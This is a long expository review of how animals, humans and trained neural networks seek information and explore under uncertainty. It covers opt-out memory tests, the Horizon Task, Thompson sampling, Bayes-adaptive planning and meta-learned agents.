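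This resembles sign-tracking, in which animals approach signals of food even when doing so gains them nothing. Pigeons peck a light that comes on shortly before food arrives, and Williams and Williams showed in 1969 that they keep pecking even if each peck cancels the food. Many rats approach and gnaw a lever that appears just before food drops into a tray elsewhere, and dogs will approach a lamp that signals food. In the tubes task, sign-tracking could explain why an animal checks a tube that it knows to contain food, but it explains less well why animals look more when they don't know which tube to approach.

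Animals also seek advance information that cannot change what they get. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) let rhesus monkeys choose whether to see a picture that revealed if they were about to receive a large or a small drink of water. The choice had no effect on the drink, but the monkeys strongly preferred the informative picture. Pigeons will even give up food for such signals. Stagner and Zentall (2010) offered them one option that led to food 20% of the time, with a colored light that showed whether food was coming, and another that led to food 50% of the time, with lights that revealed nothing. The pigeons preferred the first option. These results suggest that an animal that seeks information is not always trying to make a better choice.

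### Rats, mice and birds

Researchers have found it harder to show that rats look when they need information. Yuki and colleagues describe a study by Roberts and others in which a visual cue at a junction showed rats which path led to food. As the experimenters hid more of the cue behind a barrier, the rats made more mistakes but did not look around it. Yuki and colleagues suggest that looking may not have been worth the effort, since a rat that guessed would still find food half the time. Crows, by contrast, looked for hidden food on nearly all trials, whatever they already knew, perhaps because looking took so little effort.

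Yuki and colleagues designed a task in which looking would be useful at first and less useful later. A rat had to respond at a hole in front of it for eight seconds. A dim light then came on for two seconds in a hole behind it, and the rat earned water by going there in time. The front light stayed on, so the rat had to turn around to see whether the rear light was on. In a comparison task, the front light went out when the rear light came on, so the rat didn't need to turn around to check. The six rats looked back about three times as often in the main task as in the comparison task, and they looked back less often as they learned the timing.

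This is what one would expect if the rats looked back because they were unsure of the timing. However, they also earned the water at the hole behind them, so they may have been turning toward a reward they expected soon. That is less likely to be the whole explanation, because they earned water at the same hole in the comparison task. But in that task, they could learn to wait for a clear signal in front of them.

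Computer tasks avoid some of these difficulties by offering a help button instead of hiding food. Hataji and Goto (2024), in *Information-seeking in mice (Mus musculus) during visual discrimination*, describe a study by Castro and Wasserman in which pigeons judged whether the items in a display were the same or different. The pigeons could first press an "information" button that made the judgment easier. They pressed it more often when the judgment was harder, and some did the same in new tasks involving brightness and size. In an earlier study with sequences of icons, two of four pigeons asked for hints more often early in learning, but did not do so in a visual search task.

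Hataji and Goto built a similar task for mice. The mouse has to touch the brighter of two squares, and can first touch a third square that removes the wrong answer. On some test trials the two squares are equally bright, so the mouse can only guess without help. On others, only the correct square appears, so help is useless. If a mouse seeks help because it is uncertain, it should do so most often when the squares match and least often when there is only one, whereas a mouse that has simply learned to like the third square should touch it equally often in both cases. However, a mouse could also produce the first pattern by learning a rule about what the squares look like, such as "touch the third square when the other two are similar".

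### Declining a memory test

An opt-out test, in which the animal can decline to answer, avoids this problem by making the difficulty depend on the animal's own memory. Hampton's 2001 experiment with rhesus monkeys is the best-known example. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, calls it the standard by which researchers came to judge later work. A monkey studied a picture on a touchscreen and, after a delay, could take a memory test or decline it. If it took the test, it received a favorite food for picking out the studied picture from among others and nothing for picking a wrong one. If it declined, it always received a less preferred food. On some trials the monkey had to take the test.

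These forced trials show whether the monkey declined when it had forgotten. Suppose it remembers the picture half the time, and otherwise guesses, with a one in four chance of being right. It will get 62.5% of forced tests right. If it declines at random, it will also get 62.5% right on the tests it chooses to take. If it declines half the tests for which it has forgotten the picture, and no others, it will get 75% of the tests it takes right, and if it declines all of those it has forgotten, it will get 100% right.

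Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they had to take. They also declined more often after longer delays, and nearly always declined when the experimenter had shown no picture. The pictures changed every day, and the monkeys responded appropriately to delays and missing pictures they had not encountered in training. This is evidence that they were checking their memory rather than just following a learned rule to decline after a long delay.

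Hampton's monkeys also had to choose whether to decline the test before the answers appeared. This matters because animals often hesitate when they don't know an answer, and they might learn to decline when they notice themselves hesitating. The monkeys could not yet have hesitated over the answers, and they had no answer to reach for that could compete with declining. Hampton allows that they might instead have noticed whether they were in an attentive mood, but this would explain why they declined when there was no picture only if the picture itself triggered that mood.

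The earliest opt-out experiment lacked these safeguards. A dolphin had to press one paddle if a tone was at 2,100 hertz and another if it was lower, or it could press a third to get an easier trial. It pressed the third paddle mostly for tones close to 2,100 hertz, where it made more mistakes. Hampton notes that the dolphin could have learned which tones seldom led to a reward, or responded to its own hesitation. Testing the dolphin immediately with a new range of tones would have helped to rule out the first possibility.

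Crystal argues that even Hampton's results do not require metacognition. He and Foote had found a similar pattern in rats that judged whether a noise was short or long. The rats declined difficult judgments more often, and were more accurate when they could decline than when they could not. But Smith and colleagues then described a simple model that produces both results. In the version that applies to memory, a studied picture leaves a trace that fades, and the stronger the trace, the stronger the animal's tendency to take the test. The tendency to decline has a fixed strength, and the animal follows whichever tendency is stronger. It therefore declines when its memory is weak, and is more likely to be right on the tests it chooses to take.

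In this model, the animal can behave this way without thinking "I have forgotten", but it still tracks its uncertainty. The strength of the memory trace varies with how reliable the memory is, regardless of which picture the animal remembers, and the animal uses that strength to decide whether to take the test. Trace strength is therefore a simple record of uncertainty, though it might be useful for only one kind of decision.

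The rat experiment has another problem as a measure of confidence. A correct answer earned six pellets, a wrong answer earned none, and declining to answer earned three. With only two possible answers, a rat that guessed at random would also average three pellets, so declining could not increase its expected food. A rat that declined may have disliked the gamble or wanted to save time.

Researchers later combined the opt-out test with the choice to look. Basile, Hampton and three colleagues tested seven explanations for information-seeking in rhesus monkeys, an approach that Crystal considers more productive than looking for flaws in particular models. The monkeys could take a memory test on a computer immediately or see the answer again first. They chose to see the answer more often when their memory was poor, whether because of natural variation or because the experimenters had weakened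 it. The experiments repeatedly supported the explanation that the monkeys monitored the strength of their memories. They did not support a general habit of searching, competition between responses, or learned reactions to the monkeys' own behavior. The sight of food could not have attracted the monkeys either, because the answers appeared on a screen.

This is stronger evidence than the tubes task provides, because a monkey's memory can vary while the task it faces stays the same. It supports the claim that rhesus monkeys track how good their memory is and use this to decide when to look.

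### Whether the animals know that they don't know

Carruthers and Williams apply their distinction between uncertainty about the world and thoughts about one's own mind to experiments like these. As Subias and colleagues explain in their review, an animal might decline a test because it judges that the risk of getting no food is high. It might look because ignorance makes it curious or uncertainty makes it anxious. In Perner's terms, the animal would be in a state of uncertainty without knowing that it is.

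Ruling out hesitation as a cue does not answer this objection, because an animal can feel anxious before it sees the options. The results on effort and stakes do not answer it either, because an animal can weigh the risk of losing food against the effort of looking without thinking about what it knows. A chimpanzee that searches for a marshmallow after seeing a grape must keep track of which food it has not found, but that is also a fact about the world.

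Defenders of animal metacognition point to cases in which an animal's confidence does not match its knowledge. In several studies, monkeys with an impaired dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, behaved as though they did not know things that they did know. Healthy monkeys can also misjudge how well they have done, much as people do. Ferrigno and colleagues found that they overestimated or underestimated their performance because of indirect cues, such as how similar the pictures in a test looked.

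These findings suggest that monkeys estimate whether they are right through a process partly separate from the memory or perception it evaluates. Subias and colleagues take them as support for procedural metacognition, the form that Proust defends. Carruthers could reply that the process estimates the chance of getting the food. The experiments do not decide between these descriptions, because an animal that estimates its chance of being right will usually make the same choices as one that estimates its chance of being rewarded.

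## Directed exploration: choosing an option because it is uncertain

In the tubes task, an animal looks before it chooses, but often the only way to learn about an option is to choose it. To find out whether a new restaurant is good, a person has to eat there and give up a meal at a familiar one. Psychologists study such choices with bandit tasks, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A participant repeatedly picks one of several machines with unknown average payoffs, and each pick brings a reward and some information about that machine.

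People explore in two ways in these tasks. In directed exploration, they choose a machine because they can learn more from it. In random exploration, their choices become more variable, so they sometimes choose a machine that looks worse. Either can lead to a valuable discovery, but only directed exploration requires people to recognize which machine they know less about.

### Why ordinary choices confuse value with information

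When people choose among slot machines, they play the ones that pay well more often, so they also learn more about them. Suppose someone has averaged 60 points over eight plays of one machine and 45 points over two plays of another. They know less about the second machine, and its average is lower. If they play it next, they may want to learn more about it, or they may just be careless. If they play the first machine, they may be avoiding uncertainty or trying to score more points.

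Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, explain that value and uncertainty typically become correlated as a bandit task goes on. This may be why early studies disagreed about whether people favor uncertain options.

### The Horizon Task

In 2014, Robert Wilson and four colleagues published a task that removes this correlation. In each game, a participant chooses between two machines. Each machine's payoffs vary around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the two averages differ by between 4 and 30 points. The experimenters dictate the first four plays, which are split between the machines either one and three or two and two. The participant then makes either one free choice or six, and can see from the start which it will be.

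The forced plays determine how much the participant knows about each machine, regardless of how well it pays. What the participant learns from the first free choice can improve the other five in a game with six free choices, but is useless in a game with only one. Researchers compare the first free choice between the two kinds of game because the participant has the same evidence at that point in both.

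We can estimate how much the information should matter. Suppose a participant begins with no expectations about the machines, and after the first free choice stays with whichever machine then looks better. If both machines have paid the same on average, learning from another play adds about 11 points to the expected total from the last five choices if the machine has been seen once, and about 5 if it has been seen three times. The less-known machine is the better first choice as long as its average payout trails by less than about 4 points.

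To measure what people actually do, researchers fit this formula to their first free choices:

P(choose machine 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR + αΔI + B) / η))

ΔR is the first machine's average payoff in the forced plays minus the second's. ΔI is 1 if the first machine is less known, −1 if the second is, and 0 if the participant has seen both equally often. B accounts for any preference for one side of the screen. The information bonus, α, is how many points lower the less-known machine's average payoff can be with participants still choosing it half the time. The higher the decision noise, η, the less closely choices follow the sum of the other terms.

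| | Less-known machine 8 points behind | Machines level | Less-known machine 8 points ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bonus, noise of 4 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Bonus of 8, noise of 4 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| No bonus, noise of 8 | 27% | 50% | 73% |

The table gives the chance of choosing the less-known machine. A bonus for uncertainty makes people choose that machine more often, whether it looks better or worse than the other one. Extra noise in their choices makes them choose it more often when it looks worse, but less often when it looks better.

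Wilson and his colleagues tested 31 students, who each played 320 games. In the long games, which had six free choices, the students picked the less-known machine half the time even when it was 8 points behind. Of the 30 students in the analysis, 25 had a larger information bonus in the long games than in the short ones, and 28 had more decision noise. The best possible strategy would use a somewhat smaller bonus and no noise.

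The increase in the bonus from short to long games matters more than its size. Someone who simply likes unfamiliar machines would favor them equally in both, whereas someone who values information should favor them more when it can improve more of the remaining choices. Participants also seem to know that they are giving up immediate reward. In Solopchuk and Dayan's *Multifaceted confidence in exploratory choice*, a hundred people rated their confidence after the first free choice. Those who had picked an uncertain machine with a lower average were more confident that the choice was right for their total reward than for their immediate reward.

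However, people may not work out the value of the information each time they choose. Nussenbaum (2024) also showed participants what the machine they had not chosen would have paid. They learned the same amount whichever machine they picked, so they could not gain extra information by choosing the less-known one. They still chose it more often when more choices lay ahead. People may therefore rely partly on a habit of trying less-known options when many choices remain, which is usually useful outside the laboratory.

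The task also compares only two amounts of knowledge, so a participant could do equally well by counting plays. *Human Belief State-Based Exploration and Exploitation* provides evidence of a more gradual response. In its task, which separates reward from information, the prospect of information influenced participants' choices less as they became less uncertain.

### How much of the noise is random

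Decision noise is whatever the formula fails to predict, so people might be following a complicated but consistent rule that looks random to a researcher with a simple model. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for such rules in about 1.27 million choices that 1,392 people had made in earlier Horizon Task experiments. As in the original experiment, both the bonus and the noise were larger in long games. They then trained several kinds of neural network to predict the first free choice. If the extra noise in long games concealed a consistent rule, the networks should have improved on the formula most in those games.

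| Correct predictions of the first free choice | One free choice | Six free choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple formula, fitted to each person | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Networks that could identify the person | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| Simple formula, first game only | 88.1% | 76.7% |
| Networks, first game only | 82.8% | 75.3% |

The networks that could identify the person were about two percentage points more accurate than the formula in both short and long games, so the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of game hardly changed. In people's first games, this gap was smaller for the networks than for the formula, but only because the networks did worse, especially on short games. Giving the networks information from earlier games did not close the gap. In long games, people's choices became more predictable as the end approached.

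A bonus for the less-known machine can lower accuracy without any increase in noise. If the bonus is 8 points, for example, participants are equally likely to choose either machine when the less-known one is 8 points behind. But the fitted noise also rose in games where participants had seen each machine twice, in which the bonus plays no part. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured factors, such as boredom or where people were looking, might still explain the remaining variability.

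Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, took a more direct approach by giving 65 people the same forced plays twice, several minutes apart, without telling them about the repeat. Suppose someone picks the machine with the lower average 30% of the time. They will choose the same way both times if a consistent response to the payoffs causes all of these choices, but will choose differently in 42% of pairs (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) if their choices are random and independent.

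The participants fell between these extremes. Wang and Wilson estimate that at least 14% of the variability was a consistent response to what people had seen, so up to 86% may be random. Both parts grew in proportion when the game was longer.

Much of the noise therefore seems to be real, and people vary their choices more when exploring is more useful. But this is poor evidence that they track their uncertainty. At the first free choice, a participant in a long game has seen as much as one in a short game and should be equally uncertain about the machines. A person can vary their choices more in long games just by knowing how long the game is, whereas favoring the less-known machine also requires keeping track of which one that is.

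### Relative and total uncertainty

In other tasks, the randomness in an agent's choices can depend on its uncertainty, as it does in Thompson sampling, a method William Thompson proposed in 1933. The agent has a probability distribution for each machine's average payoff. It draws one value at random from each distribution and plays the machine with the higher draw. When the agent knows little about the machines, the draws vary widely and so do its choices, but once it knows them well, the draws stay close to its best guesses and it nearly always plays the machine that looks better.

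An upper-confidence rule instead adds a bonus to each machine's estimated payoff in proportion to how uncertain the estimate is, then plays the machine with the highest total. Both methods are shortcuts, because finding the best choice would require planning for every belief the agent might later hold.

Samuel Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, combined the two in one equation:

P(choose 1) = Φ(w₁·V + w₂·RU + w₃·V/TU)

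- V is the estimated payoff of option 1 minus that of option 2.
- RU, or relative uncertainty, is σ₁ − σ₂, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the agent's beliefs about the two payoffs.
- TU, or total uncertainty, is √(σ₁² + σ₂²).
- Φ converts the sum into a probability. It gives the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below that number.
- The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ measure how strongly each term influences a person's choices.

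The last term comes from Thompson sampling, which draws a payoff from the agent's beliefs about each option and picks the option with the higher draw. If those beliefs follow bell curves, the difference between the two draws does too, with mean V and standard deviation TU, so the agent picks option 1 with probability Φ(V/TU). If option 1 is ahead by 4 points and each σ is 3, the agent picks it 83% of the time. If each σ is 10, that falls to 61%.

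When the chance of choosing option 1 is plotted against V, relative uncertainty shifts the curve sideways because it favors the more uncertain option. If w₂·RU is 0.5, a person chooses option 1 69% of the time even when the two options look equally good. Total uncertainty changes the slope of the curve. Greater total uncertainty makes the person less responsive to any difference in value, but it favors neither option, because the last term is 0 when V is 0.

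Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras tested these predictions on 116 people in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration* (2018). Each person played 30 games of ten choices between two machines, each labelled "safe" or "risky". A safe machine paid the same amount every time, so one play revealed its payoff. A risky machine's payoffs varied. When one machine was safe and the other risky, the curve shifted toward the risky one, with no significant change in slope. When both were risky, the curve was flatter than when both were safe, with no significant shift.

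The researchers also compared versions of the equation, using a score that penalizes extra terms and is lower for better models. The score was 13,493 with V alone, 12,874 with V and RU, and 12,689 with all three terms. This comparison matters because people might also choose more erratically between two risky machines just because they learn about them less well.

If w₃ is positive, even choices that look random depend on uncertainty. An agent that uses only Thompson sampling never gives an option a bonus for being uncertain, but it still tracks its uncertainty, because that uncertainty determines how much its choices vary. Ambrogioni's learner, which could not learn to consult a map, worked this way. An experimenter who looked only for an information bonus would miss that such an agent tracks its own uncertainty.

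The three weights are hard to separate, though. Witte and colleagues fitted the equation to choices in a similar task and then tried to recover the weights from simulated data. They found a correlation of −0.79 between the weights for V and V/TU, which suggests that one term can largely replace the other. In their data, V/TU accounted for almost all of the influence of value, whereas in Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras's data, V alone fitted far better than V/TU alone.

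The labels create another difficulty, because some people may like the word "risky". An ideal learner's uncertainty about the risky machine has a standard deviation of 3.7 points after one play of each machine, and 2.0 after three more plays of the risky one. A bonus for uncertainty should shrink as the uncertainty falls, whereas a liking for the label should stay the same. None of the models that Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras compared included a constant preference for the label.

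Brain studies support the distinction between directed and random exploration. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* reports that relative and total uncertainty were associated with different patterns of brain activity in 31 people who were scanned while playing safe and risky machines. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* reports that using magnetic pulses to disrupt a region at the very front of the brain during the Horizon Task affected directed exploration but not random exploration.

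### Avoiding the uncertain option

People do not always favor what they know least about. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* describes an experiment in which 194 people explored four tables, each with two decks of colored cards, to learn which deck on each table had more cards of a given color. On each turn they chose between two of the tables and turned over a card. They earned nothing until a test at the end, which came at an unpredictable time, so their only reason to choose a table was to learn.

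Participants usually chose the table they were more uncertain about. But on the roughly one-fifth of turns when they knew very little about either table, they strongly preferred the one they knew better. The researchers suggest that this saves mental effort. People who did this decided faster and learned no less. Participants' choices followed an ideal learner's uncertainty more closely than they followed the number of cards already seen.

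Avoiding uncertainty in this way is also evidence of tracking it, because the choice still depends on how uncertain each option is. An experimenter who averaged over all the turns would underestimate how strongly uncertainty influences people, because seeking and avoiding it would partly cancel out.

People can also appear to prefer familiar options simply because they tend to repeat their last choice. Witte and colleagues estimated a negative uncertainty bonus for people choosing among four machines whose average payoffs changed constantly. In such a task, the machine a person has just played is usually the one they know best, so a habit of repeating the last choice would look like avoiding uncertainty.

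Rats respond to the horizon in the opposite way from people. In *The effects of time horizon and guided choices on explore-exploit decisions*, Wang, Gerken and colleagues built a Horizon Task in an arena with feeders that gave sugar water. In each game, a light usually guided the rat to one of two feeders before it could choose freely. Each feeder gave a fixed amount, between zero and five drops, for the whole game. The rats used what they learned, trying the other feeder 95% of the time if the first gave nothing and 28% if it gave five drops.

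With one free choice, a rat should try the unknown feeder if the known one gives two drops or fewer, since an unknown feeder gives 2.5 on average. With six free choices, the rat should also try the unknown feeder when the known one gives three drops, because it would then get an average of 20 drops in total instead of 18. People playing a similar game explored more when they had more choices ahead. But when four rats played short and long games in the same session, they tried the unknown feeder less often in the long games.

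The rats may have explored more in short games because the payoffs changed more often. The researchers tested this by making the feeders give a random amount on every visit. The rats then explored more, and their choices also became noisier. Game length had affected only how much they explored, so the researchers concluded that changing payoffs could not be the whole explanation. But a feeder that is random on every visit differs from one that changes after each game, so the test does not prove this.

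The reversal is uncertain, because there were only four rats and the length of the game changes the best first choice for only one payoff size, three drops. Still, the rats showed no sign of valuing information more when they could use it more often. They clearly compared the known feeder with what they expected from other feeders, but they could do that without planning to use what they learned.

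### Losses, expectations and learning models

According to *How the threat of losses makes people explore more*, people explore more when they might lose something than when they might gain something, possibly because they rely on simple rules. In a version of the Horizon Task that included losses, the 34 people in the analysis chose the less-known machine more often when the machines took points away. But their information bonus was larger in long games, which had more free choices, than in short ones by the same amount for gains and losses, so the extra preference under losses did not come from wanting information.

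The participants' expectations may explain it. Suppose someone expects a machine to pay about 40 points and gives that expectation the same weight as one observed payoff. One machine has paid 60 in a single play, and another has averaged 60 over three plays. The person should estimate 50 for the first and 55 for the second, because a single play does less to outweigh the expectation. The less-known machine then looks 5 points worse. If the person instead expects to lose 40 points and both machines have taken an average of 60 per play, the estimates are −50 and −55, and the less-known machine looks 5 points better. A Bayesian learner can therefore avoid or favor the less-known option without wanting to learn anything about it.

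The estimated bonus also depends on how the researcher thinks people learn. Guo and Yu (2021), in *Revisiting the Role of Uncertainty-Driven Exploration in a (Perceived) Non-Stationary World*, reanalyzed choices by 21 people among three machines. In half the games, the experimenters had made participants play one machine four times, another twice and the third not at all. The payoffs were stable, but in the model that best fitted the choices, people expected them to change.

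In that model, people's estimates for machines they are not playing drift downward. If they play one of those machines anyway, something else must have made up for its low estimate, so fitting the model yields a larger uncertainty bonus. By this analysis, uncertainty drove more than half of the first free choices in the games with unequal information. Reward explained more of these choices under a simpler learning model, and noise explained more under a model in which people believed the payoffs were stable. A researcher who assumes the wrong kind of learning can therefore mistake directed exploration for random exploration.

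These measures are also more reliable for groups than for individuals. Witte and colleagues tested 175 people twice, six weeks apart. In the Horizon Task, the group favored the less-known machine more in long games than in short ones on both occasions, but a person's first score only weakly predicted their second. The reliability of the directed exploration scores was 0.30, where 1 means that people keep exactly the same relative positions. It was about 0.51 in each of two other bandit tasks, and people who explored more in one task did not reliably do so in another. Using simpler models, the researchers did find a tendency toward directed exploration that was common to all three tasks, but it was closely related to people's working memory.

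## Bayes-adaptive behavior in trained agents

An agent could plan ahead instead of adding a bonus to uncertain options. It would consider how each action will change its later beliefs and how much reward those beliefs will help it earn. Behavior that maximizes expected total reward in this way is Bayes-adaptive. Researchers have worked out what this behavior looks like in simple tasks and tested whether networks trained only to earn reward learn it.

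### Planning for what one will learn

Michael Duff set out the standard model, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in 2002. It pairs the state of the environment, such as a robot's location, with the agent's probability distribution over how the environment works. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain that a table of counts can represent this distribution. If the counts for a move are three for the kitchen and one for the hall, the agent gives the kitchen a probability of 3/4. Every move adds one to a count, so the agent can foresee how each possible result would change its beliefs.

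The value of the best plan obeys a Bellman equation, which defines value now in terms of value one step later:

V(s, b) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′, b′)]

- s is the state of the environment, and b is the agent's distribution over how the environment works.
- R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action *a*.
- P(s′ | s, a, b) is the chance of reaching state s′, averaged over everything the agent considers possible.
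- b′ is the distribution the agent would have after seeing the action lead to s′.
- γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

The value of a state and a set of beliefs is the reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the states and beliefs that action could lead to. Because this value depends on the updated beliefs b′, an action that yields little reward now can still be best if it leads to better-informed choices.

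Suppose an agent has two pulls to divide between two slot machines. It knows that one pays 0.55 on average. The other pays 1 or nothing, and the agent has never tried it and considers every chance of winning from 0 to 1 equally likely. The untried machine's expected payoff is 0.5, so an agent with a single pull should choose the known machine.

With two pulls, the agent should try the other machine first, even though its expected payoff is lower, at 0.5. A win would raise that expectation to 2/3 and the agent would stay, while a loss would lower it to 1/3 and the agent would switch to the known machine. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55, or 1.108. Starting with the known machine yields 0.55 + 0.55, or 1.10, because the agent learns nothing that would give it a reason to switch. With three pulls, the advantage of trying the other machine first grows from 0.008 to 0.067,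 because the agent can use what it learns twice.

The best choice also depends on how much the agent already knows about the other machine:

| Earlier results on the other machine | Its expected payoff | Its expected payoff after another win | Total if the agent tries it first | Total if the agent starts with the known machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0.667 | 1.108 | 1.10 |
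| 1 win, 1 loss | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.075 | 1.10 |
| 9 wins, 9 losses | 0.5 | 0.524 | 1.05 | 1.10 |

The expected payoff is 0.5 in every row, but only the untried machine is worth trying. An agent that stored only the 0.5 would have to treat all three cases the same way.

Exact planning of this kind soon becomes impractical. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues calculate that the number of combinations of state and beliefs an agent might reach is multiplied by the number of states at every step. With only five states, there are nearly ten million combinations after ten steps.

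### Why an agent that acts on one sample never consults a map

Thompson sampling avoids this planning by acting on a single random draw from the agent's beliefs. In the two-machine example, the agent would try the unknown machine whenever it drew a chance of winning above 0.55, which would happen 45% of the time. This rate would be the same with a thousand pulls left as with one, when the information is useless. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) therefore classes Thompson sampling as "probability matching" and Bayes-adaptive planning as "deliberate exploration".

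The difference matters most when an action is useful only for what it reveals. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) uses such a task, called the oracle bandit. An agent has six pulls on eleven machines. One of the first ten pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh, the oracle, pays a tenth of the winning machine's number, so a payout of 0.3 means machine 3 pays 5. The oracle never pays more than the other machines, but pulling it once reveals which machine pays 5.

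If a Thompson sampler draws the possibility that machine 7 is the winner, it pulls machine 7, because an agent that knew this would have no use for the oracle. The same is true whichever winner it draws, so it never pulls the oracle. It has to search by trial and error and would earn 14.4 on average over six pulls, ignoring discounting. An agent that starts with the oracle would earn 25.55. Maps and questions to other people are like the oracle, which is why Ambrogioni's learner, described earlier, could not learn to use them.

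Ambrogioni also splits the value of the best plan into the value of current information and the value of future information. The first part is what the agent would earn by drawing one possibility and sticking to it until the end. In the oracle bandit this is 8.4, because the agent has a one in ten chance of picking the winner. The remaining 17.15 is the value of what it could still find out.

An agent that pulls the oracle is not a pure Thompson sampler. But the oracle is the best first move in every round of this task, so an agent could also learn to start there out of habit.

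### Training a network to adapt

A network can learn to explore well without doing this planning itself. In memory-based meta-learning, researchers train a recurrent network, which updates a memory at every step, on a long series of related tasks, such as choosing between a new pair of slot machines each time. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it updates its memory and what it does next. The researchers then fix the weights and test the network on new tasks. It can still adapt during a task because its memory retains information from earlier steps.

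*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta et al., 2023) explains why such training should favor Bayesian answers. In its example, a biologist has measured three insects of a new species, at 16, 12 and 15 centimeters, and wants to predict the length of the next. Species averages vary around 10 centimeters with a standard deviation of 3, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2. Bayes' rule then gives a prediction of 13.8 centimeters, with a standard deviation of 2.3. The prediction is a little below the average of the three measurements because most species are smaller.

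Researchers can train a network to make such predictions by showing it many simulated species and scoring it on the probability it gave to each new length. Aitchison proved in 1975 that no method has a better average score across the species than Bayesian prediction. The training therefore pushes the network toward Bayesian predictions, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it.

The same reasoning applies to rewards. The policy that earns the most reward on average across the training tasks is the Bayes-adaptive policy for an agent whose starting beliefs match how common those tasks were. However, Binz and colleagues know of no theorem guaranteeing that training will find the best solution.

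### How closely trained networks match ideal agents

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this idea on 14 tasks simple enough for them to calculate ideal behavior. In ten of the tasks, the network had to predict the next item in a random sequence, such as the flips of a coin with an unknown bias. In the other four, it chose between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. Each episode lasted 20 steps and had a new coin or new machines. The researchers trained ten networks on each task.

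The trained networks behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents. The comparison used predicted probabilities in the prediction tasks and total reward in the slot-machine tasks, because several policies there can be equally good. Networks trained on the same task differed at first but all converged on the same behavior. Networks without memory, which saw only a fixed number of recent steps, did much worse when that number was small. Seeing the whole episode almost closed the gap in some tasks but not in others.

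The comparison for slot machines is less exact than the one for predictions. The ideal player scored each machine on its results so far, using Gittins indices, and chose the one with the higher score. This method is exactly optimal for an endless game with discounted rewards, but a player with only 20 pulls should explore less as the end approaches. Comparing total reward would barely show whether the networks had learned to reduce their exploration in this way.

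Similar behavior doesn't show that a network tracks the same things as the ideal agent, so Mikulik and colleagues tested whether each system could simulate the other. They gave both the same inputs and trained a small network to translate the memory of one into the memory of the other. They then measured how closely the translated memory matched the real one, and whether the system that received it produced the same output as the system it came from.

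Translating the trained network's memory into the ideal agent's worked well on both measures. When the ideal agent's memory was translated into the network's, the outputs did not always match. The researchers think that the networks store details they don't need. For example, the ideal agent has the same memory after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, because it records only the number of heads and tails. A network may store the two sequences differently, and in that case the counts aren't enough to reconstruct its memory. The method may have added to the mismatch, because it used average values for the parts of the network's memory that the translation didn't cover.

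In the slot-machine tasks, even the untrained networks used as a control, whose weights were still random, often had memories that matched the ideal agent's about as closely as those of trained networks. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect", in which a large random network tends to end up in a different state after every history and so records everything that has happened without having learned to. A flexible enough translator can then work out the counts from that state. Kuo and colleagues later found the same thing in their own untrained networks.

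These untrained networks store the information without using it, like the agent that never plays back its recording of the clues. A close match between memories is therefore poor evidence that a network tracks its uncertainty. The trained networks also produce the right outputs, which is stronger evidence because the untrained ones do not.

### Exploration without a reward for exploring

Mikulik and colleagues' networks got no bonus for gathering information. Rentschler and Roberts investigated when exploration can arise without such a bonus in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025). They trained Llama 3.2, a language model with three billion parameters, to estimate how much reward each action would bring. The model then always took the action with the highest estimate.

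In one task, the model chose among three slot machines. In another, it had to cross a small grid to a goal without falling into holes, and earned more for getting there faster. Each episode was a single pull or a single attempt to cross the grid, and the same machines or grid stayed in place for a block of episodes before changing. The researchers varied the average length of the blocks and how much of its past the model could see, measured in tokens (the units of text a language model reads). Scores were scaled so that an agent acting at random gets 0 and one that knows the best actions gets 1.

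| Average episodes per block | Tokens of memory | Slot machines | Grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 1,024 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| 30 | 256 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 64 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 32 | −0.05 | Not reported |

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration emerges from pure reward-seeking if tasks recur and the agent has enough memory, and that it disappears if either is missing. But their scores measure reward, so they don't show directly that the model stopped exploring. When the machines change after every pull, no strategy can beat chance, however much it explores. An agent that can't remember its results can't benefit from exploring either. The scores therefore show when exploring increases reward, which is also when an agent would have a reason to learn to explore.

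The researchers had expected a third condition to be necessary, that the agent care about later episodes. To test this, they trained the model to count only the reward from the current episode. Such an agent has no reason to seek information about the slot machines that would only help it later. The model still did about as well with the slot machines as before.

They attribute this to a "pseudo-Thompson" effect. The model reads a long, messy record of its past, and irrelevant details in it can affect its reward estimates. When the model has little evidence about a machine, these details may push its estimate up or down, much as a random draw from its beliefs would. With more evidence, the details have less influence and the model settles on one machine. Consistent with this, when the researchers ran many trials with the same machines, the model's choices varied a great deal early on and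 less later.

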